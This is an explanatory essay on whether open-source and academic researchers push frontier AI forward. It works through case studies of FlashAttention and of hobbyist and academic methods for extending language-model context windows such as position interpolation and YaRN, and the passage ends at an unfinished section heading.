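# Can open-source and academic groups push frontier AI forward, and how much does the variety of their research add?

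## What the claim is and what it takes to test it

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Universities, nonprofits, small firms and hobbyists publish methods, code and models that anyone, including those companies, may use. Advocates of open research hold that this work moves the most capable systems forward, because many people trying different things will find what a few large teams miss. Sceptics reply that work at that level now takes more computing power, data and specialist staff than outsiders can get, so outsiders mostly adapt models that others have paid to develop.

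### How developers make a language model

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units with connections between them. Training adjusts the strength of each connection, which is a number called a weight, or parameter. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

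Almost every leading model is a Transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its main operation, attention, lets the network draw on the relevant parts of the earlier text. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score for each, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. The output for token i is the sum over j of a(i,j) · v(j), where a(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) and d is the length of the query. After "The keys to the cabinet", a well-trained network can give "keys" a large share and so assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Because the network compares every token with every earlier one, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred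 times as many comparisons, and a good deal of outside research has gone into reducing this computation.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network, and an algorithm called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

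Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a sum. This stage also produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

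All this calculation is called compute, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to complete a run of that size. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a technique that reaches the same performance with half the compute is worth a lot of money. Such a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of two. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that can pay for training at or near the highest capability of the day.

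### Outsiders, and companies that give models away

The word "open" covers two kinds of release. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, but the developer usually withholds the training data and the full recipe. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight models. The fully open ones come from smaller organisations: the research collective EleutherAI, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the company Hugging Face and the Marin project. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data.

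The difference is large for research. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). People who download such a model can run and modify it, but they cannot study how its training data shaped it or test a new architecture at the scale where new behaviour appears.

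Outside groups here means universities, nonprofits, hobbyists and small firms that publish their methods and do not train the most capable models. This excludes Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which release their models' weights but have large budgets, so their success is poor evidence of what a university laboratory can contribute. Public arguments about "open source AI" often fail to distinguish such companies from outside groups.

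### The argument from access, and three limits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make a case for outside contributions, although they urge caution overall about releasing the strongest models. They argue that when a developer releases a trained model, more people can experiment because they can build on it instead of starting from nothing. These people bring different perspectives and are less bound by commercial aims, and frontier labs can use the technical and conceptual knowledge they produce in their next systems. Seger and colleagues think this contribution may be especially valuable if outsiders pursue strategies with "a high variance", meaning approaches that differ widely from one another, but they do not test whether outsiders' approaches do differ widely. They also mention that people who learn their trade on open models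 enlarge the pool from which labs hire, which is a slower way to contribute.

How much this helps depends, in their analysis, on the kind of progress. Integration progress means finding new uses for existing models, as when the language-learning company Duolingo built ChatGPT into its product, and it gains the most from openness. Safety progress also gains, because some research on understanding and correcting models requires access to their weights, but researchers outside the labs often lack the machines to run the largest models. Capability progress, a rise in what the most capable systems can do, gains the least. The analysis counts fine-tuning as integration because a fine-tuned model relies on abilities that the original developer paid for, so a great deal of hobbyist work does not count as capability progress. Whether faster capability progress is desirable is also disputed. Seger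 and colleagues called the matter "hotly debated", and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing it.

Shortages of compute, data and talent hold outsiders back. Compute is expensive. Seger and colleagues put the price of training a new foundation model at $10–100 million in 2023 and cited projections of $1–10 billion. The free stock of high-quality text might run out within a few years, leaving developers to buy new data or pay people for feedback. The leading labs offer high salaries, and smaller ones struggle to fill posts.

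Later testimony from within one outside group, Ai2, supports this. Nathan Lambert, who helped build its fully open OLMo models, told Turing Post in February 2026 that Ai2 had spent millions of dollars on machine-written training data for one model generation, and he put frontier labs' compute spending at "almost like billions". Ai2 might have to spend millions more on data for skills that the closed labs prize. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) also names the shrinking supply of open data as a crucial obstacle to fully open research.

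Some of the pressure has eased since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits training spread over several sites, along with distillation, with making AI projects less dependent on large central computing sites. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because this needs an existing teacher, it spreads advanced capability without directly pushing the frontier forward.

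Seger and colleagues conclude that advances at the frontier will come "nearly exclusively" from frontier labs in leading countries, but add that staff at those labs can use open-source innovations in their giant training runs. Their conclusion is therefore about where record-setting models are trained, and it leaves open where the ideas in those models came from. A lab could train every record-setting model and still get half its methods from universities. The shortages of compute, data and talent may also limit some kinds of research more than others. Training at 10^26 FLOP needs all three in bulk, while finding a better way to calculate attention might need one good student and a few chips.

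### What the optimists say

The usual precedent is Linux, the operating system whose core Linus Torvalds released for anyone to modify. Its contributors built a rival to Windows and macOS, which had far more resources behind them. Zemlin (2025), the head of the Linux Foundation, argues in *We Have No Moat* that open source innovation has moved faster than closed innovation for decades, and expects the same in AI. Zemlin's examples include Hugging Face's imitation of an OpenAI research assistant within a day of its launch in early 2025, and a Stanford project that turned an open model into a reasoning model with 1,000 examples and about $30 of training. Both projects quickly copied something a frontier lab had already shown could work.

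The Open Source Initiative, in *Openness Made All of This Possible* (2026), points out that even closed labs train their models with open software and on a published architecture. This is important, but the architecture came from Google, so it is better evidence for the value of publishing than for the value of open-source and academic groups.

The comparison with Linux fails because a programmer needs only the source code to change a program, whereas a model also depends on training data and weights, which its developer can withhold and nobody can rewrite by hand. A volunteer can test a change to Linux on a home computer, but testing a change to how a frontier model learns may take a training run that costs millions of dollars.

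A more specific case for the outsiders came from inside Google, where a memo titled "We Have No Moat" circulated in early April 2023. A moat is an investor's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the leaked text that May and added that they disagreed with it. Sernau pointed to what happened after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked on 3 March. Nine days later somebody had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. By 3 April a group at Berkeley had released Koala, a chatbot that cost $100 to train; in more than half of comparisons, users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled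 to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He explained this by saying that research institutions all over the world were "exploring the solution space in a breadth-first way", trying many approaches at once where a company follows a few.

Most of the models on Sernau's list were built on models that Meta had pretrained, and their low prices left out the cost of that pretraining. Vicuna, one of the best, was trained on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. Sernau also predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI, but by late 2026 they had not. The remark about breadth-first search could still be right even if outsiders never train a leading model, and it is the part of the memo most worth testing.

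Lambert is this more modest kind of optimist. In the Turing Post interview, Lambert saw no reason to think that open models would catch up with closed ones, expected a lag of six to nine months to persist, and said that resources and talent determine outcomes. Open models would still be "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", because they allow exploration that companies cannot really nurture. *Why I build open language models*, an October 2024 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares the daily work to white rice, meaning solid, well-documented models that let other groups take up ideas Ai2 had no time to finish. Lambert claims that Ai2 sometimes gets right what frontier labs have not, citing the dataset behind its image-and-text model Molmo, but admits that it can be years behind them in learning from human feedback. These admissions make the case more believable,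 but it is hard to check because a payoff expected over ten years may still be to come.

The industry's own statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out in July, when the US government was considering restrictions on open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. It argues that downloadable models spread AI through the economy, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. By early August, Willison counted 235 companies behind it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic. The statement says little about frontier research beyond asking for more compute and shared datasets for researchers and start-ups. It reserves frontier-scale capability for "genuine frontier problems" and recommends efficient, specialised models for everything else. This is mostly a case for what Seger and colleagues call integration progress, and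 the number of signatures is not evidence for the claim about capability.

### Five questions for each case

General arguments will not take the question much further, because each side can accept the other's best examples. Studying particular inventions is more informative, provided we ask the same questions about each one.

1. Who had the idea? Credit is often mixed, since researchers move between universities and companies or work for both at once, and a technique may have ancestors in either place.

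2. What did it cost to find? If a few chips and a few months were enough, the shortage of compute did not keep outsiders from contributing at the stage of invention. If the discovery took a large cluster, the sceptics have a point.

3. Who proved it at scale? A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a very large one, or may make its training unstable. Researchers call the survival of a result from small models to large ones scale transfer. Whoever pays for the large test supplies part of the contribution, and that may well be a company.

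4. Do frontier labs use it? This is the hardest to check. Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share even their loss curves. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers", as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Usually the best available evidence is indirect: a lab's public code, a remark by an employee, or the technical report of an open-weight model from a company working near the frontier.

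5. Would the labs soon have found it anyway? An idea that three companies were about to reach saved them a few months at most. Independent rediscovery points that way. A long delay between publication and first use points the other way, as does a reason for companies to have neglected the idea, such as poor early results or no obvious product. Variety in outside research would matter most for ideas of that neglected kind.

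## FlashAttention: faster attention from a university lab

FlashAttention is a method of computing attention that gives the same result as the standard method but runs faster and needs much less memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced it in *FlashAttention* (2022), when most of them worked at Stanford. Nearly every leading model spends part of its computation on attention, so a better method is useful to any frontier lab.

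### Why attention is slow on a GPU

For a whole text, researchers write attention with matrices. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, so for N tokens each matrix has N rows and d columns. The calculation has three steps:

S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

S holds the score of every token against every other, softmax converts each row of scores into shares, and O is the output. Each layer of a model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

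Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have a large, slow main memory and a small, fast one. The main memory of Nvidia's A100, the chip Dao and colleagues used, holds 40 or 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory is split into 108 stores of 192 KB each, next to the arithmetic units, and delivers about 19 terabytes a second in total. The standard attention program computes S and writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the result, P, and reads P back to multiply it by V.

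For a text of 8,192 tokens with d = 128, S has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million, which fill 134 MB at two bytes each. Q, K, V and O take only about 2 MB each. Writing and reading both S and P moves 537 MB, which takes an A100 at least 0.27 milliseconds. The two matrix multiplications need 4N²d operations, about 34 billion, which the A100 finishes in 0.11 milliseconds at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. So the chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. With 32 heads, the score matrices of a single layer also fill 4.3 GB of memory.

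Most earlier attempts to speed up attention reduced the arithmetic by approximating the result, as linear attention does. Dao and colleagues pointed out that many of these methods ran no faster in practice, because their designers had counted operations and ignored memory traffic.

### The algorithm step by step

The obvious remedy is to work on small pieces of S in fast memory and never write out the whole matrix. Softmax makes this difficult because each share depends on a sum over the entire row, so FlashAttention keeps running totals. The steps below follow the order of the 2023 version. In the original, the outer loop went through the blocks of keys and values.

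1. The program splits Q, K and V into blocks of rows. With blocks of 128 tokens, the example has 64 blocks of queries and 64 of keys. A block takes 33 KB, so several fit in fast memory together.

2. It loads one block of queries, then brings in the blocks of keys and values one after another. For each pair it computes a 128 × 128 tile of scores in fast memory.

3. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores s(j) and values v(j), it updates all three:

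   m′ = max(m, largest s(j))

   ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s(j) − m′)

   o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σ e^(s(j) − m′) · v(j)

4. After the last block it divides o by ℓ and writes the result to main memory.

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the computer to represent. The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals whenever a larger score appears. Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first block and 5 and 2 in the second. After the first block, m is 3 and ℓ is e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1 + e⁻³. The result is 1.203, the same as summing over all four scores at once.

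Training also has a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. The standard program stores P for this pass. FlashAttention stores only m and ℓ for each query, about 66 KB in the example instead of 134 MB, and recomputes each tile when the backward pass needs it. This adds arithmetic, but arithmetic takes little time compared with moving data to and from memory. In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model, Dao and colleagues measured 75.2 billion operations for FlashAttention and 66.6 billion for the standard program. FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

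They also proved that standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory, while FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the size of the fast memory. The saving is large because d² is usually many times smaller than M. They showed that no exact method can beat this rate for every size of fast memory.

### The results in 2022, and why eight chips were enough

Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with FlashAttention on eight A100s in 6.9 days. Training took 21 days with Hugging Face's widely used program and 11.5 with Megatron-LM, which was already tuned for speed. All three models predicted text almost equally well. The whole run was about 1.7 times faster than with Megatron-LM, a smaller gain than on attention alone because the rest of the network took as long as before. FlashAttention also used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods, and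 its memory use grew in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of that length.

That allowed longer inputs. With FlashAttention, a small GPT-2 model with four times the usual context length trained faster than the same model did with Megatron-LM at the usual length, and it predicted text better. On Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path joins two points, earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than chance, which is 50%. A Transformer using FlashAttention scored 61.4%.

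These models were small even then, but that mattered less than it would for most inventions. Researchers have to test a new optimizer in a large training run. Dao and colleagues proved that their algorithm computes exact attention, so a model trained with it should learn the same things as it would with standard attention. A developer can check the code by comparing its output with the old program's, and can measure the speed in a few training steps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, makes this point about mathematically equivalent speed-ups in general, but notes that testing at scale still requires a lot of hardware for a short time.

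Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2022 paper used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/160,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, so the true total was higher, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of thousands before a shortage of compute looked like a serious obstacle to this kind of research.

FlashAttention is exact only up to rounding error, because computers round their results and doing the same sums in a different order changes the last digits. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) compared several programs with a high-precision reference. At 16 bits per number, FlashAttention's typical error was 1.7 times smaller than the standard program's, because it keeps intermediate results at higher precision. At 8 bits, which is faster, the error was nearly 50 times larger than at 16. Shah and colleagues left open how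 low-precision attention affects large-scale training, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines cases where training with flash attention breaks down. Testing speed-ups that lower precision therefore requires someone to pay for a large training run.

### From Stanford to Meta and Nvidia

The first version left most of the A100's computing power unused. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed by spreading a single long text over more of the chip and by doing fewer operations outside matrix multiplication, each of which takes about 16 times as long on the A100 as one within it. On the H100, a newer Nvidia chip, the second version reached only 35% of the chip's peak speed. Shah and colleagues rewrote the program so that the chip computes the softmax for one tile while it multiplies matrices for another.

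The next chip, the B200, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, which became a bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on other parts of the chip. It also corrects for a new maximum only when the maximum has risen a lot.

| Version | Where the authors worked | Nvidia chip | Share of peak speed |
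|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Mostly Stanford | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Princeton, Stanford | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI | H100 | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Together AI | B200 | Up to 71% |

A university group chose the problem and solved it, with help from companies from the start. Dao and colleagues built on Nvidia's published attention code, and an Nvidia engineer's explanations helped them. Their funding came from American public bodies, including the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and military research offices, and from many corporate sponsors, including Microsoft, Intel and Google Cloud.

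By 2024 the work had shifted toward companies. On the third and fourth versions, every author with a university post also had a company one. Meta, the cloud company Together AI and Princeton supplied the computing for the third. Nvidia's engineers explained the H100's programming model to Shah and colleagues and gave them one of the ideas they used. For the fourth version, the team's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, lists the same three suppliers of computing plus xAI, a frontier lab.

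This dependence arises because the program, unlike the mathematics of 2022, does not carry over from one chip to another, as Dao and colleagues warned at the time. The third version does not run on the B200 because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on, according to the team behind PyTorch, an open-source library many researchers use to build models. Each new chip therefore requires another round of specialist programming, and the people who know the chip best work for its maker. *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for improvements, describes improving the fourth version further as work that demands deep hardware expertise and a lot of repetitive debugging.

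The latest step, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), came from Meta and Colfax Research, a small firm, and involved no university. Their program is 7.3% faster on average than the fourth version of FlashAttention, though slightly slower in one common case. In one profile of the code, removing all remaining idle time would have added only 3.7% to its speed. The program also approximates every exponential in part of the calculation, which makes the result slightly less exact and slightly weakens the case for skipping a large training test.

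One development favours outsiders. Zadouri and colleagues wrote the fourth version in a tool based on Python, a popular, fairly simple programming language, and the computer now prepares the code for use 20 to 30 times faster. They believe people with a few months' experience of GPU programming can now add useful extensions. That might bring back some of the variety lost as the work became more specialised, but researchers would still need the chips.

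### Who uses it, and how long the labs would have taken

In this case, unusually, there is direct evidence from a frontier lab. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that both open-weight models used the Flash Attention algorithms to save memory and speed up training, and cites the 2022 paper. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of H100 time, so even a small percentage saved was worth far more than the original experiments had cost. OpenAI trained with its own optimised code, so it may have taken the method from Stanford more than the program. Barnett's catalogue of 36 techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also includes FlashAttention.

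Evidence about closed models is less direct. Nvidia has built many of the fourth version's techniques into cuDNN, its library for running neural networks on its chips, and cuDNN now performs about as well as that version. A lab can therefore benefit from the research without installing FlashAttention and without anyone outside knowing. xAI also contributed computing time, which suggests it is interested in the results.

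It is unclear whether the labs would have developed FlashAttention on their own, but Google came close. Six months earlier, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) presented an exact method that used the same running maximum. When running a model on a text of 16,384 tokens, the method cut the extra memory 59-fold but was 13% slower than standard attention. In training, it cut the extra memory 32-fold but was 35% slower. Rabe and Staats were trying to save memory, and they tested on Google's own chips, TPUs, where arithmetic and memory speed are already well matched for attention. They later gave this match as one reason they had not seen the speed gains that Dao and colleagues got on GPUs.

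Other parts of the idea were even older. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein had published the running calculation of the softmax in 2018, and Nvidia already had code that fused the steps of attention into one program. The Stanford group added the decision to focus on minimising memory traffic, a simpler backward pass, and a working program that was faster in practice.

All this makes it unlikely that the labs would have gone without FlashAttention for long. They ran huge numbers of GPUs, so they had a strong reason to look for faster attention. But the softmax trick had been public for four years while many researchers worked on approximations instead. Rabe and Staats thought the memory saving had been "simply overlooked by the community". A reasonable guess is that the method would have arrived a year or two later, though nobody can check this. Publication also mattered, because a company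 that found the method first might have kept it secret, and its competitors would then have had to discover it themselves.

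## Longer context: from hobbyist posts to OpenAI's open-weight model

FlashAttention cut the time and memory needed to process long texts, but a model also has to learn to handle them. In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA had a context window (the longest text a model can take in at once) of 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, and its predictions deteriorated sharply on longer texts. That summer, two pseudonymous hobbyists, a team at Meta and a small open-source group found ways to extend context windows with little computation, and OpenAI later used one of these methods in an open-weight model.

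### How a model keeps track of word order

The attention formula ignores word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted average unchanged, so a Transformer needs a separate signal for each token's position. The 2017 design added numbers to each token to mark its absolute position. Jianlin Su wanted an equally simple method that would reflect the distance between two tokens instead. Su (2021) presented rotary position embedding, or RoPE, in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a series of blog posts in Chinese. According to Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024), all six people who wrote the paper that followed worked at Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company.

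RoPE changes the queries and keys. It treats the d numbers in a query as d/2 pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, the model rotates pair j around the origin by an angle of m · θ(j), where

θ(j) = 10,000^(−2j/d), for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

It rotates the keys in the same way. When the model multiplies a query at position m with a key at position n, each pair's contribution depends on position only through the difference between the two rotation angles, (m − n) · θ(j). The score therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they are in the text.

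The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. With d = 128 there are 64 pairs. The fastest turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,400 tokens. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones distinguish tokens thousands of places apart.

EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a post from 2021, brought RoPE to researchers outside China and tested it. In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, training converged about 30% faster with RoPE than with learned absolute positions, and 10–20% faster than with the relative method from Google's T5 model. The rotations added 1–3% to the running time. In The Gradient's *Gradient Update #1*, Horace He, an engineer at Facebook and EleutherAI, warned that inventors often tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. RoPE convinced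 him because three programmers had each implemented it independently and seen strong improvements. Google and Meta then tested RoPE at scale, at their own expense, by using it in PaLM and LLaMA.

### Why the window ends where training ended

RoPE can fail badly on longer texts, even though it supplies an angle for any position. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, a paper from Meta. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking at random among seven tokens. On books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096.

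Chen and colleagues explained this by treating the score as a sum of waves, one for each pair, whose heights depend on the query and the key. Training keeps the sum reasonable at distances up to 2,048 but doesn't constrain it at longer distances. When they fitted such a sum to random values within the training range, it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but passed 8,000 outside it. A score that large would draw all the attention to a single token.

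Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, looked at the individual pairs instead. In LLaMA, 23 of the 64 pairs turn too slowly to complete a circle within 2,048 tokens, and the slowest turns only 14 degrees. A longer text rotates these pairs to angles that did not occur in training. *LongRoPE2* (2025), which presents a later method, gives the same diagnosis.

### Stretching the window

A hobbyist known as kaiokendev published the first fix in June 2023. Ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts had not worked, and neither had random positions. Kaiokendev instead squeezed the new positions into the old range, which took one line of code. To extend the context from 2,048 positions to 8,192, the program divides each position by 4, so the last token moves from position 8,191 to 2,047.75. All the distances between tokens then fall within the range the model was trained on, though it needs some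 further training with fractional positions.

Chen and colleagues had found the same trick and called it position interpolation. They learned of kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper and acknowledged it as concurrent work. Their tests were much more thorough. They fine-tuned models with up to 65 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, using 32 to 128 A100s, and extended the smaller models' context windows to 32,768 tokens. At that length, the 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.77, better than the original's at 2,048, because the extra text helped it predict. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning had raised the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560. They also proved an upper bound on the error from interpolation that is about 600 times smaller than the bound for going beyond the trained range, although Peng and colleagues later found it a poor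 guide to how models behave.

Dividing every position by 4 has a cost. The fastest pair now turns 14 degrees per token instead of 57, so the model finds it harder to tell the order of neighbouring words. Another hobbyist, bloc97, noticed this and posted *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size* on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, according to which they struggle to pick up fine detail when their inputs contain only slow waves. The post left the positions alone and raised the base of the formula, 10,000, to

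b′ = 10,000 · s^(d/(d − 2))

where s is the stretch factor. For s = 4 and d = 128, the new base is about 40,900. The slowest pair then turns exactly four times more slowly, as with interpolation, and the fastest does not change.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn, original | Positions divided by 4 | Base raised to 40,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (fastest) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 2nd | 7.3 | 29 | 7.4 |
| 33rd | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 |
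| 64th (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

bloc97 had worked out the formula "during lunch" and had neither the time nor the machines to fine-tune a model. The change took three lines of code, and LLaMA could then read longer texts with no further training. But some of the middle pairs do not slow down enough. The 43rd pair got through at most 0.77 of a circle in training, and with the new base it turns 1.23 times over 8,192 tokens, so it still reaches unfamiliar angles. Users therefore had to set s higher than the stretch they wanted. The post itself used 8 where interpolation used 4.

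The next version, which bloc97 posted on GitHub, sorts the pairs by how many circles they complete within the training length. Pairs that complete more than 32 keep their speed, those that complete less than one slow down by the full factor s, and the rest get a mixture of the two speeds. In LLaMA these groups contain 17, 23 and 24 pairs respectively. YaRN, which came out about two months after the Reddit post, combines this "NTK-by-parts" rule with multiplying every attention score by (0.1 · ln s + 1)², or about 1.3 for s = 4, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to results, without a theory to support it.

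*YaRN* had four authors, including people from Nous Research (an open-source AI group), EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. The paper's contact addresses at Nous begin with "bloc" and "emozilla". The name "emozilla" is also on another Reddit post the paper builds on, whose method adjusts the stretch as a text grows. The hobbyists had evidently become the paper's lead authors.

### How good YaRN was

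Peng and colleagues tested all four methods on LLaMA 7B with ten long documents. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 on them at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | At 8,192 tokens, s = 4, no fine-tuning | At 32,768 tokens, s = 16, after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 6.18 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | Over 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.11 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 2.77 |

The NTK-aware rule did badly at the full length, for the reason above, but with s = 8 it scored 4.24 at 8,192 tokens, much better than interpolation. After fine-tuning, YaRN was barely better than NTK-by-parts, so most of the improvement came from treating fast and slow pairs differently.

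They then extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to 128,000. They were short of compute, so they started the last run with the model from an earlier run and trained on texts of only 64,000 tokens. The models still worked at 128,000 tokens, where they found a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text more than 99% of the time. Extending the 7-billion-parameter model took 384 A100-hours, or two days on eight chips. Even at the chips' top speed, that is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than Barnett's estimate for the original FlashAttention experiments.

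Their main claim was that YaRN needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. A side-by-side test supports the second number. When they doubled Llama 2's window, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, and interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000. But YaRN used only 2.5 times less data in that test, and the paper never derives the figure of 10. Extending the window also made the models somewhat worse on short texts. The 13-billion model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.8 to 51.9, which is more than the "minimal" loss they describe.

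Perplexity and hidden numbers are also weak tests of whether a model can use a long text. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), from a group at Princeton, reports that methods with minimal training, including YaRN, fail even a simple test of finding one fact in a long text. This is hard to reconcile with the 99% and suggests that the earlier result depended on the filler text or the model. A developer who wants a model to reason over long documents still has to pay for training on them.

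### Letting a head ignore everything

OpenAI's model also includes something close to another blogger's idea. Because the shares of attention add up to one, a head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. In *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post from July 2023, the software developer Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / (1 + Σ exp(s(k)))

Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −5 each. Ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the three together get about 2%, so the head adds almost nothing to the output. Miller had a convincing argument but no experiments, and asked readers to test it.

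Two months later, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, known as the StreamingLLM paper. The team had noticed that models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. These tokens act as a sink for attention that isn't useful elsewhere. When a program discards the oldest tokens to save memory, it removes the sink, and the model's predictions become far less accurate. Keeping the first four tokens was enough to prevent this. The team also trained small models with an extra token that served only as the sink, and this worked better than Miller's formula.

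OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, published in August 2025, names both RoPE and YaRN. OpenAI used YaRN to extend the context to 131,072 tokens in the layers that attend to the whole text. The card also describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of each head, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which lets the head attend to no tokens. In effect, OpenAI replaced Miller's 1 with exp(b), where b is learned separately for each head. Setting b to 0 gives Miller's formula. "Similar" could mean either that OpenAI took the idea from one of these sources or that it arrived at the idea independently.

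### Released weights, and who deserves the credit

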